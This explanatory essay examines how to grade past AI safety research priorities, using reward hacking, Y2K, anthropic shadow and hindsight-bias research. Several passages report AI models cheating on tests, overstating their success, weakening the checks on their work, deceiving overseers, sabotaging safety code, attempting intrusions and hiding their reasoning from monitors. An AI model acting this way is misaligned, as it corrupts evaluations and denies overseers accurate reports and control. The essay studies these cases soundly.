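# How to judge past AI safety research priorities when no catastrophe has settled the matter

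## What a judgment of research relevance claims

AI safety research is work on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It covers tests for dangerous abilities, training methods that make a system behave as its developers intend, tools for monitoring and stopping a system in use, and preparation for failures that these measures don't prevent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) divides the field in roughly this way. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it.

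Much of this work would be worth doing even if AI never caused more than expensive accidents. Some funders and researchers also back it because they believe it will help prevent a catastrophe, meaning harm to whole societies or to humanity that nobody could readily undo. One much-discussed form is loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about whether this will ever happen. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest likelihood but think it would be severe enough to justify preparing for it.

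A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe. In one threat model, developers train an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions) on a score that only roughly captures what they want. The agent learns to raise the score in ways they did not intend. A more capable agent takes over the mechanism that produces the score, and then has a reason to stop people from taking it back. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists such "reward tampering" as one way an AI could escape human control. Other threat models start differently, for instance with a person who uses AI to design a weapon. A line of research can matter a great deal under one threat model and hardly at all under another.

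Laboratories, foundations and individual researchers all choose which lines of research to pursue. Foundations leave the clearest written record of these choices. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, now named Coefficient Giving, offered roughly $40 million over five months in *A Call for AI Safety Research*. Its guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), lists 21 research areas, with a star on the foundation's favourites and a dagger on topics that face a high bar. Individual researchers also publish ratings, as Andrew Critch did in 2020.

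A star of this kind expresses a judgment of relevance, which is a claim made at a given date that a line of research would help prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. Money and careers devoted to one area are unavailable to others. If a funder could learn which of its earlier choices were sound, it would know how far to trust its methods, advisers and view of the danger when making its next grants.

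### Six claims in one judgment

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is old enough to look back on. It set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. One was reward hacking, in which an agent finds an easy way to maximise its formal objective that defeats the designer's purpose. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no messes, so it closes its eyes. The paper traced the problem to general causes, such as sensors that show an agent only part of the world and measures that track success only until an agent optimises them hard.

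Google employed several contributors to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, presented the paper as a turn from speculation towards practical engineering. The same week, Karnofsky (2016) recommended it in a post of the same title for the funder Open Philanthropy, addressing anyone who wanted to know "what sorts of research we would be most excited to fund" to reduce risks from advanced AI.

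That recommendation sounds like a single claim. It depends on at least six.

| Component claim | Applied to reward hacking | Can anyone check it in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Real systems will hack their rewards unless someone finds a remedy | Yes |
| Escalation | Reward hacking can grow into a catastrophe | No, apart from some early steps |
| Usable result | Research can produce a remedy that works | Partly, on present systems |
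| Adoption | Developers will use the remedy | Partly, mostly from their own statements |
| Counterfactual | The remedy would not have come as soon without this effort | No |
| Side effects | Harm that the research causes does not outweigh its benefit | No |

A simple formula shows how the claims combine:

*Net benefit = p(occurrence) × p(escalation) × p(result) × p(adoption) × p(counterfactual) × L − H*

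Each *p* is the probability of one claim, given that those before it hold. *L* is the harm that the research would prevent if all five claims hold, and *H* is the expected harm from its side effects. If a funder puts each of the five probabilities at 80%, their product is about 33%. If the funder then learns for certain that the failure occurs, the product rises only to about 41%, because the other four probabilities are still 80%.

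**Occurrence.** In 2016 there was little evidence of reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues cited agents that exploited glitches in video games and an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead picked up radio emissions from a nearby computer. Evidence is now plentiful. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that leading models exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the task, though they disavowed such tactics when asked. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. It ran five models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and they tried to cheat without being prompted to in between 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute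 tried to cheat*. The institute treats these figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases.

The behaviour also occurs outside tests. The research group Transluce studied real coding sessions, looking for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, and classed nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe. Rogero (2026) cites the study in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

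So reward hacking does occur, but the record is mixed on the bolder forecast by Amodei and colleagues that it would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and Rogero lists studies with conflicting results. Definitions have also widened. AISI counts any action outside the bounds of a task, which is broader than the gaming of a formal objective that the 2016 paper described.

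**Escalation.** Amodei and colleagues did not argue that reward hacking leads to catastrophe. They set aside "extreme scenarios" about superintelligent agents because they thought such discussions easily become speculative. They came closest when they remarked that an agent whose reward depends on a human would have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Anyone who credits their paper with foreseeing a route to catastrophe got that claim from somewhere else. Karnofsky's endorsement depended on the claim, because he was writing about a cause that Open Philanthropy had chosen for its potential risks.

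Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) have since tried to make the link precise in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They concede that most known cases of reward hacking are benign, and they define catastrophe using two baselines. The upper one is the best result available from an agent that knows nothing about the world or human wishes, and so does nothing of consequence. The lower one is the result when a highly capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to those wishes. Performance is catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the two. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid. An idle agent leaves the grid as its human operators had it, and one that acts at random causes minor disruptions at worst, so only a competent agent could do serious damage. They prove that, under stated conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed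 objective about outcomes will fall below the threshold unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The proof does not establish whether real systems meet these conditions, and developers can revise an objective that produces bad results.

Experiments and incidents provide evidence about the early steps. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a model that Anthropic trained in programming environments where it could cheat. The model went on to deceive its overseers and sabotage code for the safety study itself. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that during a misconfigured AISI test that no model could have solved, one model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. It did no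 damage, but AISI thought the attempt could have succeeded against weaker infrastructure. In the most serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other victims. According to Rogero, they apparently did so to cheat on their assigned tests. This is strong evidence that reward hacking can lead to real intrusions, but how far a containable intrusion is from an irreversible loss of control is still a matter of argument.

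**Usable result.** The 2016 paper lists possible remedies, including capping the reward, combining several rewards, isolating the agent from its reward signal, and setting "trip wires", deliberate weak points that raise an alarm when an agent exploits them. It says that these would probably not solve the problem fully, and that a capable agent might recognise a trip wire. Ten years later Rogero finds no remedy that holds up as capabilities grow. Tests that are harder to exploit do reduce hacking. Another technique, "inoculation prompting", aims to prevent the worse behaviour that can spread from hacking rather than the hacking itself. Developers tell a model during training that hacking is acceptable, so that a model which learns to hack does not also learn to defy instructions. In Anthropic's experiments this sharply reduced deception and sabotage, although later work found gaps. Inoculation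 prompting is not on the 2016 list, so its success is stronger evidence for the paper's choice of problem than for the approaches it proposed.

**Adoption.** Anthropic says that it already uses inoculation prompting. OpenAI says that changes to its grading during reinforcement learning (training by reward) helped make GPT-6 Astra better aligned than its predecessor. Both companies are describing their own products. Casper and Mindermann, however, say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents but that developers lack the incentives to use them. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, argued that safety techniques must become effective enough to give developers a competitive advantage.

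Differences between developers are consistent with uneven adoption, though other differences in training could also produce them. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranges from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. The figures depend heavily on the test. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 4.1% for the same Claude model in scenarios by the security company Gray Swan.

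**Counterfactual.** A coding agent that fakes its results is a poor product, so developers had a commercial reason to work on reward hacking whether or not any foundation took an interest. Amodei and colleagues noted as early as 2016 that the problem could require substantial extra engineering in existing systems. A funder has to believe that its money adds something to the work developers would do anyway. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explicitly claims that the funder's planned activities "wouldn't be redundant with those of other funders". Nobody can observe how the years after 2016 would have gone without the paper or the grants.

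**Side effects.** Research that makes rewards harder to game also makes agents more useful, which may bring dangerous agents sooner. The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings, is partly about this. A safety technique can also worsen the problem it is meant to fix. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads it can catch cheating. Rogero reports that when developers use the monitor's verdict in training, models can learn to hide their reasoning and keep cheating. A full account would have to weigh every such harm against the research's benefit, which nobody has measured.

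### The judgment, the judge and the research

A retrospective score can apply to a judgment, the person who made it, or the research that followed. Karnofsky's endorsement of June 2016 is a judgment, so grading it means asking how well the evidence available that month supported the component claims. Vague praise is hard to grade. For example, a mid-2016 newsletter on the Future of Life Institute's website called the paper a "very promising new AI safety research agenda", and we can't tell from that phrase which of the six claims its writer accepted.

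Grading a judge means estimating how reliable someone is over many judgments, since anyone can be right once by luck. Funders also back people on this basis. Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million to the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, for its president Jason Matheny to spend at his discretion, and cited his past work on technology and security. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*, a summary of a call for proposals, lists track record and strategic judgment among the criteria.

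The research can still be good on other grounds. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the 2016 problems with real cases and looks for aspects that the original definitions missed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) still uses the 2016 paper's distinctions between kinds of accident. This lasting use suggests good conceptual work, but it is weak evidence about the funder's judgment, because a study of reward hacking could make coding agents reliable and win wide respect without addressing anything that would lead to a catastrophe.

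The three are hard to separate in the 2016 case. Karnofsky disclosed that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy, so the foundation's enthusiasm was not an independent check on the researchers' view of what mattered.

### Ex ante, ex post and ground truth

An *ex ante* assessment is based on what people knew when they made the decision, and an *ex post* assessment is based on what they know after the outcome. The ex ante evidence for judging Karnofsky's endorsement includes the video-game glitches and the accidental radio, but nothing that METR and AISI found later.

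The *ground truth* is the fact we would check a judgment against if we could observe it. For a forecast of rain, the ground truth is whether it rains, which we can observe. For a judgment of relevance, it is whether the research made a catastrophe less likely. Checking that would require comparing what happened with what would have happened without the research, which we can't observe.

An assessment made in 2026 can therefore check some of the component claims against what has happened, but others are still forecasts. Observers now know that models hack their rewards and know something about which remedies work on present systems. They are still forecasting escalation, much as Karnofsky was. Someone who calls the 2016 judgment correct because today's models cheat on tests has confirmed that the problem occurred, but has relied on present opinion for most of the other claims.

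## Why the absence of a catastrophe settles little

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, but at least four different situations could explain that. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore not enough to show that safety research is helping, as a supporter might conclude, or that the danger was imaginary, as a sceptic might.

There are four possible reasons why no AI catastrophe has happened, and the absence of one doesn't show which is correct. Research may have averted a real danger, or the danger may never have been real. The danger may be still to come, because present systems lack some ability that a catastrophe would require. Or it may have been real and the research did nothing about it, so only luck prevented a catastrophe. Funders should respond differently in each case. They should give more money to research that averted a danger, but none to protection against an imaginary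 one. If the danger is still to come, they have time to prepare. If only luck has prevented a catastrophe, they urgently need to try something else.

### What ten quiet years are worth

A likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying by it turns the odds someone gave before the observation into the odds they should give afterwards:

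*odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio*

Suppose that without research the chance of a catastrophe is 1% every year, and that a line of research either halves this chance or does nothing. If the research does nothing, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. If it works, the probability is 0.995¹⁰, or 0.951. Dividing 0.951 by 0.904 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.05. Someone who began 50% confident that the research works should be about 51% confident after those ten years.

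The likelihood ratio is small because a quiet decade was likely whether or not the research worked. Even research that eliminated the 1% annual risk would give a ratio of only 1.11. If the research halved the risk, it would take about 457 quiet years to reach a ratio of 10, which most people would regard as fairly strong evidence.

A catastrophe would also tell us less than one might expect. Its probability within the ten years is 9.6% if the research does nothing and 4.9% if it works, a ratio of about 2 to 1, so a catastrophe would lower the 50% credence that the research works to about 34%. Research that halves a risk could be well worth funding even if a catastrophe still happened.

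These figures depend heavily on the baseline, meaning the annual risk without the research:

| Annual risk without research | Ten quiet years if research does nothing | Ten quiet years if it halves the risk | Likelihood ratio | A 50% credence becomes | Quiet years needed for a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.990 | 0.995 | 1.005 | 50.1% | about 4,600 |
| 1% | 0.904 | 0.951 | 1.05 | 51% | about 457 |
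| 10% | 0.349 | 0.599 | 1.7 | 63% | about 43 |

A decade without a catastrophe is modest evidence that the research works if the chance of one without the research was 10%, and practically no evidence if that chance was 0.1%. Experts disagree about this baseline, so two people can accept the same arithmetic and still disagree about what the last ten years show.

The absence of a catastrophe is also evidence about how high the risk would have been without the research. If the research does nothing, ten years without a catastrophe are 2.6 times more probable at an annual risk of 1% than at 10%. So people who believed in the higher risk, and who would therefore give the research the most credit for preventing a catastrophe, also have the most reason to lower their estimate of the danger.

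Suppose the baseline risk is 10% a year and someone gives each of the four situations a credence of 25%. Ten quiet years are certain if the danger was never real, or if it is still to come and has posed no risk so far. They have a probability of 0.599 if research halved the risk, and 0.349 if the research was useless and luck held. After the quiet decade, "never real" and "still to come" each rise to 34%, while "averted" falls to 20% and "luck held" falls to 12%. If there was a present danger, it is now more likely that the research reduced it, but it is less likely that there was a present danger at all. No number of quiet years could distinguish a danger that was never real from one that is still to come, because both make quiet years certain.

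The arithmetic also assumes that the risk is the same every year. But the risk from AI presumably grows as systems become more capable, so the absence of a catastrophe in 2017 is weaker evidence than its absence in 2026 would be.

In an online debate in 2026, a sceptic wrote that he saw no clear evidence that the AI safety movement had improved the course of AI. A defender of safety work replied with a list of achievements, including better-staffed government safety institutes, independent evaluators and programmes that train new researchers. Another participant objected that these were all intermediate steps, and that the sceptic doubted whether they led to better outcomes. The defender answered that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

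When critics complain that no one can point to a disaster safety research has averted, a defender can fairly answer that the risk so far has been zero. But then the research deserves no credit for the absence of a catastrophe. With zero risk, the probability of a decade without a catastrophe is 1 whether or not the research works, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The premise of zero risk is open to dispute after the Hugging Face attack, although that attack fell far short of a catastrophe.

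### The preparedness paradox and the Year 2000 problem

When preparation works, little goes wrong, and people may conclude that the preparation was unnecessary. This mistake is called the preparedness paradox. A health service that contains an outbreak early, for example, cannot point to mass deaths as evidence that its spending was necessary.

The paradox is a reason not to dismiss a danger just because it did no harm. It can't show that the danger was real, because the same calm would follow an unnecessary programme. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, pointed out how this affected the people deciding what to do about the Year 2000 computer problem. Those who recommended a full programme of repairs ran little risk, since they could always credit a calm outcome to the repairs, while those who recommended waiting would take the blame if something failed.

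The Year 2000 problem is a useful test because some countries prepared much less than others. Early programmers had saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s many people feared that systems, including the chips inside lifts and industrial equipment, would fail together on 1 January 2000. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on the problem, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Quiggin cites estimates of A$12 billion for Australia, which he suspects is too high, and as much as US$500 billion for the world.

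Very little failed when the year 2000 began. The Senate committee's list of American problems includes late Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies, trouble with emergency phone lines in several places and a degraded spy satellite system. Abroad, the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage and a nuclear power plant had faults that did not affect safety. Quiggin writes that the most serious failure reported in Australia and New Zealand as the new year began was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date.

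If the repairs had prevented a collapse, countries that made few repairs should have suffered badly, and many people expected them to. Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* summarised the Senate committee's forecast in early 1999 that the most serious effects would come abroad. Critics regarded Italy as the least prepared of the rich countries. Its official Year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Yet Quiggin found that these countries were evidently unaffected by computer failures, and that small businesses and schools that had made no repairs had few problems when they reopened in January.

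Defenders of the spending argue, among other things, that the countries that prepared little also depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that the problem should have been worst in the less advanced of the countries that used computers widely, because they had many old mainframes and old programs.

Another reply is that late starters borrowed what others had learned. The Senate committee admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising" and thought it had underestimated how much repair work other countries did in the last two months of 1999. It also noted that multinational companies had helped their host countries prepare and that contingency plans had worked better than expected. Many organisations abroad set their computers' clocks back. Quiggin objects that borrowing could not have helped much if, as the warnings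 had claimed, engineers needed to check huge numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia shouldn't have waited and borrowed too, if that worked so well for Italy.

The committee also suspected that many failures went unreported. Thirty-two countries told the official international website that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some there. The committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, said that people abroad "were simply embarrassed" about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. It is plausible that countries hid billing errors and brief outages, but a national power failure or a banking collapse would have been much harder to hide.

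The comparison is strong evidence against the claim that the largest programmes averted a general collapse. It is weaker evidence about preparation in general, because Italy did repair some critical systems and others took precautions late. The comparison tests the extra spending in countries such as the United States and Australia. Quiggin accepts that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems, and his preferred policy of "fix on failure", repairing systems only when they break, made an exception for a few systems that had to run without interruption.

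Some of the most useful evidence about the Y2K bug arrived before January 1, 2000. Forecasts in late 1998 and early 1999 put the failure rate of embedded chips at 2–3%. By the last quarter of 1999, analysis of test results had cut the estimate to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. People could therefore learn from tests, without waiting for midnight, that chip failures were unlikely to cause the disaster many had feared.

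The committee still judged the spending justified, because testimony and research in 1998 and early 1999 had made the threat look real and the consequences of doing nothing look too serious to risk. This defence rests on what was known beforehand, so the calm of January 2000 can't refute it. Quiggin's criticism also rests, at least partly, on what was known beforehand. He argues that evidence for a cheaper policy was available early in 1999 and decisive by the middle of that year. For instance, he notes that many organisations had already entered their 2000 financial year without serious trouble.

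The quiet outcome of Y2K did not settle the public argument either. The Canberra Times article *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* describes how advocates of the repairs cite the lack of breakdowns as evidence that the money was well spent, while sceptics call the same programme a wasteful failure. Quiggin's *Y2K*, which looks back after 25 years, found that hardly anyone had changed their mind. It also noted that little peer-reviewed research had compared the costs and benefits of the possible responses.

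AI safety has no comparison as good as Italy was for the Year 2000 problem. That problem had a fixed date and affected millions of separate systems, some of which nobody had repaired. An AI catastrophe has no fixed date, and it could spread from one developer to everyone, including the users of developers that had taken every precaution.

### The anthropic shadow

The calculations so far assume that someone would be alive to notice a catastrophe. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would ever look back and find it in their history. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes survivors underestimate such risks. Their argument runs as follows:

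1. Scientists estimate the risk of rare natural disasters partly by counting the traces that past ones have left.
2. People can count these traces only on a planet where no disaster has wiped out their ancestors.
3. The histories that people can observe are therefore an unrepresentative sample, with fewer deadly disasters than the underlying risk would usually produce.
4. So an estimate that comes straight from the historical record will tend to be too low, and the error grows with the deadliness of the disaster.

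They illustrate this with a supervolcano. Let *P* be the chance of an eruption in a given period and *Q* the chance that humanity survives it. Among the histories in which people survive the period, the share that contain an eruption is

*PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)*

With *P* at 0.5 and *Q* at 0.1, this comes to 1/11, or about 9%, while the true chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high. As *Q* approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

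Their paper is mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids, and they note that deep history generally tells us little about human-made ones. But the same reasoning would apply to a score for AI safety research. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, anyone able to ask whether the last decade was quiet will find that it was. The quiet would then have a probability of 1 whether or not the research worked, so the likelihood ratio would fall from 1.05 to 1.

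In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. He says our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, and that it doesn't matter in itself that we could not easily have had different evidence. He accepts that survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But he argues that their survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and that the two effects cancel out.

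Suppose that life has survived for 11 periods with one eruption on record, and that the chance of surviving an eruption is 0.1. The observed rate is 1/11, but according to the shadow argument, the true chance of an eruption in each period could well be 1/2.

| Evidence | Probability if the true chance is 1/2 | Probability if it is 1/11 | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.0014 | 0.391 | 1/11, by about 281 to 1 |
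| One eruption on record, given survival | 0.386 | 0.099 | 1/2, by about 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.00054 | 0.0386 | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

Anyone who considers only the middle row will think the record understates the danger. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect, which means interpreting new evidence without regard to how probable the hypothesis already was. Survival had already made a chance of 1/2 very improbable, and the single eruption is far too little evidence to make it probable.

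Thomas also asks us to imagine Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where eruptions on Earth can't hurt her. Jill could have watched life on Earth die out, but Jack could never have found such an event in his own past. Both know the same history and that Jack is alive. Jill can clearly treat Earth's long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. The only thing Jack knows that she doesn't is "I am Jack", and Thomas sees no reason why that should change his estimate of the eruption rate.

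Survivorship bias is a real error in cases that look similar. Thomas gives the example of David, who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. David learns almost nothing about the diet from this, because he would have found some centenarians even if it were unhealthy. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100, he would have good evidence for the diet. Thomas argues that we can't tell from survival alone which of these cases ours resembles, so we have to look at how we got the evidence.

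*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* relies on contested views about how to reason from one's own existence, as the paper acknowledges. Readers tested its argument in the comments on a forum post of the same title by Rose (2024). One commenter, trammell, supposed that the yearly risk of extinction was either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal credence in each. After one year of survival, credence in the higher risk falls to about 36% under both leading theories of reasoning from one's own existence. If the anthropic shadow argument held in full, it would stay at 50%.

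Lukas Finnveden replied that the two theories give different answers if there are two planets. Under one theory, which treats each of us as a random draw from all observers, credence in the higher risk falls only to about 38.5%. Trammell attributed this difference to a separate puzzle about how many observers will ever exist. Finnveden found that persuasive, and also doubted that any significant shadow exists. So even under the less favourable theory, survival keeps most of its value as evidence.

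If Thomas is right, people may count years without a catastrophe as evidence about its probability, even if nobody would survive it, but those years are still only weak evidence, as calculated above. Jack can estimate the rate of eruptions with confidence because his record covers very many generations. The record for advanced AI covers about a decade, and for most of that time the systems were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe.

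## Hindsight bias: seeing past events as foreseeable

No catastrophe has tested the judgments that funders made in 2016, but some of the lesser events they worried about have happened. Leading AI models now hack their rewards, for example. Anyone who grades those judgments today knows something the funders did not. Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning that an event happened, to rate it as more foreseeable than the evidence at the time warranted. An evaluator with this bias will give too much credit to people who expected the event and too much blame to people who doubted it.

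*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reports that psychologists have discussed the bias in more than 800 papers, and divides it into three parts. Suppose that in 2016 a grant-maker thought there was a 30% chance that reward hacking would become a common problem, and it did. If she now remembers thinking the chance was 50%, her memory has shifted towards what happened, an effect the paper calls memory distortion. If she believes that AI development was bound to produce reward hacking, she sees it as inevitable. If she believes she knew all along that it was coming, she sees it as foreseeable.

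These parts can occur separately. The grant-maker might find an old email in which she wrote 30%, and still feel that the outcome was inevitable. The study *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19* found differences between the three parts, although Roese and Vohs warned in 2012 that little research had separated them.

Hindsight bias resembles the curse of knowledge, which is the difficulty of ignoring what we know when we judge what a less informed person knows or understands. Unlike hindsight bias, the curse of knowledge doesn't require a past event. For example, a researcher may overestimate how many readers will understand the term "reward tampering" because she knows it herself. The two overlap when an evaluator who knows the outcome tries to judge what a funder could have known beforehand.

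Roese and Vohs distinguish hindsight bias from learning from events by what people use the new knowledge for. A funder should use everything it knows in 2026 to choose that year's grants. Hindsight bias arises when someone uses that knowledge to judge how well a person reasoned in 2016.

### The experiments

Fischhoff (1975, reprinted in 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they knew little about, with four possible outcomes. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between British forces in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how the war had ended, but each group got a different ending, so three of the four were false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

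| Outcome | Average estimate by students who read no ending | Average estimate by students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British in fact won, but the false endings raised the estimates too. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four different events. In all 24 comparisons, students who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher average probability than students who read no ending, and the average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

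The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one version of the experiment, students who had read that the British won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who had read that the Gurkas won rated it at 4.11. Something similar can happen to an evaluator who rereads *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its examples of agents that exploited glitches in video games now look like early warnings, but a reader in 2016 had less reason to pick them out.

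Fischhoff then tested whether people could set the outcome aside if they tried. He told 80 students how each event had ended and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. Another group of 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome. The guesses of those in the group who had read an ending were 8.7 points too high. This last task is close to what an evaluator does when deciding what a funder should have expected.

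While these students judged events they had read about minutes earlier, *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. There were 119 participants and fifteen possible outcomes, according to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their forecasts. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not happened.

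Too many of the events that people had originally forecast as very unlikely took place. This error disappeared when they recalled their forecasts, because they remembered giving low probabilities to almost nothing that later happened. Someone who grades their own record from memory may therefore think their forecasts were better than they were. This can affect later decisions. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment on horse races in which researchers encouraged hindsight bias in some participants, who then became more confident about similar bets and more willing to make them. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who find the past unsurprising may face many surprises in the future.

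Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, ran the experiments closest to judgments about research. Their participants read how a scientific experiment was designed, and some also learned its result. Those who knew the result considered it more likely. Slovic and Fischhoff were responding to observers who sometimes say a study was unnecessary because its results were predictable. Such observers may be overestimating what they would have predicted. A funder could make the same mistake about a safety project whose findings now seem obvious.

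Later attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the 1975 experiment in which students tried to ignore the outcome. With 890 participants, they found that the estimates of people who knew the outcome and people who didn't differed by an average of 0.60 standard deviations. They repeated the first of Slovic and Fischhoff's experiments on research results with 608 people and found a smaller effect of 0.40.

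Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment from Fischhoff's 1975 paper in a preregistered study of 431 people in Brazil. They found no difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. A list of replications of Fischhoff's paper records another failure, by Pinto in 2024, but the entry is worded so similarly to the 2025 report that both may rest on the same data. Researchers have reported hindsight bias in many settings, and these results don't overturn that finding, but they make it unsafe to assume that every evaluator will overshoot by ten points.

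The direction of the error can also depend on who is judging. According to Roese and Vohs, people who were in control when something went wrong tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. So a funder that neglected a danger may underestimate how foreseeable it was, while its outside critics may overestimate it.

### When a shift in hindsight is justified

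Fischhoff conceded that his students might have learned something legitimate from the outcome, since nobody can say for certain what probability a single war deserved, but he doubted that this explained his results. The philosopher Brian Hedden goes much further in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019). He argues, for two independent reasons, that learning what happened often makes it rational to think the earlier evidence was stronger than it had seemed.

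An evaluator rarely has all the evidence that the original decision-maker had. Hedden's example is a juror who must decide whether a railway company should have expected a derailment. A long-time employee would have seen things on the track that no court document records. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so the derailment makes it more likely that this unseen evidence pointed to one. Similarly, four contributors to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* were friends and advisers of Open Philanthropy, and they could have told Karnofsky things that never appeared in print.

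The other reason applies even if the evaluator has all the evidence, because she may be unsure what it shows. Hedden imagines someone who analyses data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember which of two versions of a formula is correct. One version gives an exposed person a 0.999 chance of cancer and the other gives 0.001. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the first version is probably correct, so the outcome has helped the analyst interpret the same data.

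This reasoning puts a limit on how far an estimate should move. Suppose an evaluator asks how likely it looked in 2016 that reward hacking would become common. She thinks that the evidence of the time supported a probability of either 20% or 60%, and gives each reading a credence of 50%. Her best reconstruction is the average, 40%. She then takes into account that reward hacking did become common:

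1. The event was three times as probable on the 60% reading as on the 20% reading, so the likelihood ratio is 3.
2. Her odds between the two readings were 1 to 1, and they become 3 to 1. She now gives the 60% reading a credence of 75% and the 20% reading 25%.
3. Her new reconstruction is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, which is 50%.

A rise from 40% to 50% is therefore justified, and only a rise beyond 50% is bias. An evaluator who concludes that the event was 80% likely on the evidence available in 2016 is showing bias, because even the higher of the two readings gives only 50%.

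The same calculation works for any set of readings:

*justified figure = m + v ÷ m*

*m* is the average of the figures that the evaluator thinks the evidence might have supported, weighted by her credence in each. The variance *v* is the average squared distance from *m*, weighted in the same way. In the example *m* is 0.4 and *v* is 0.04, which gives 0.5. If she is certain what the evidence supported, *v* is zero and the outcome shouldn't change her estimate. The more uncertain she is, the more she is justified in raising it.

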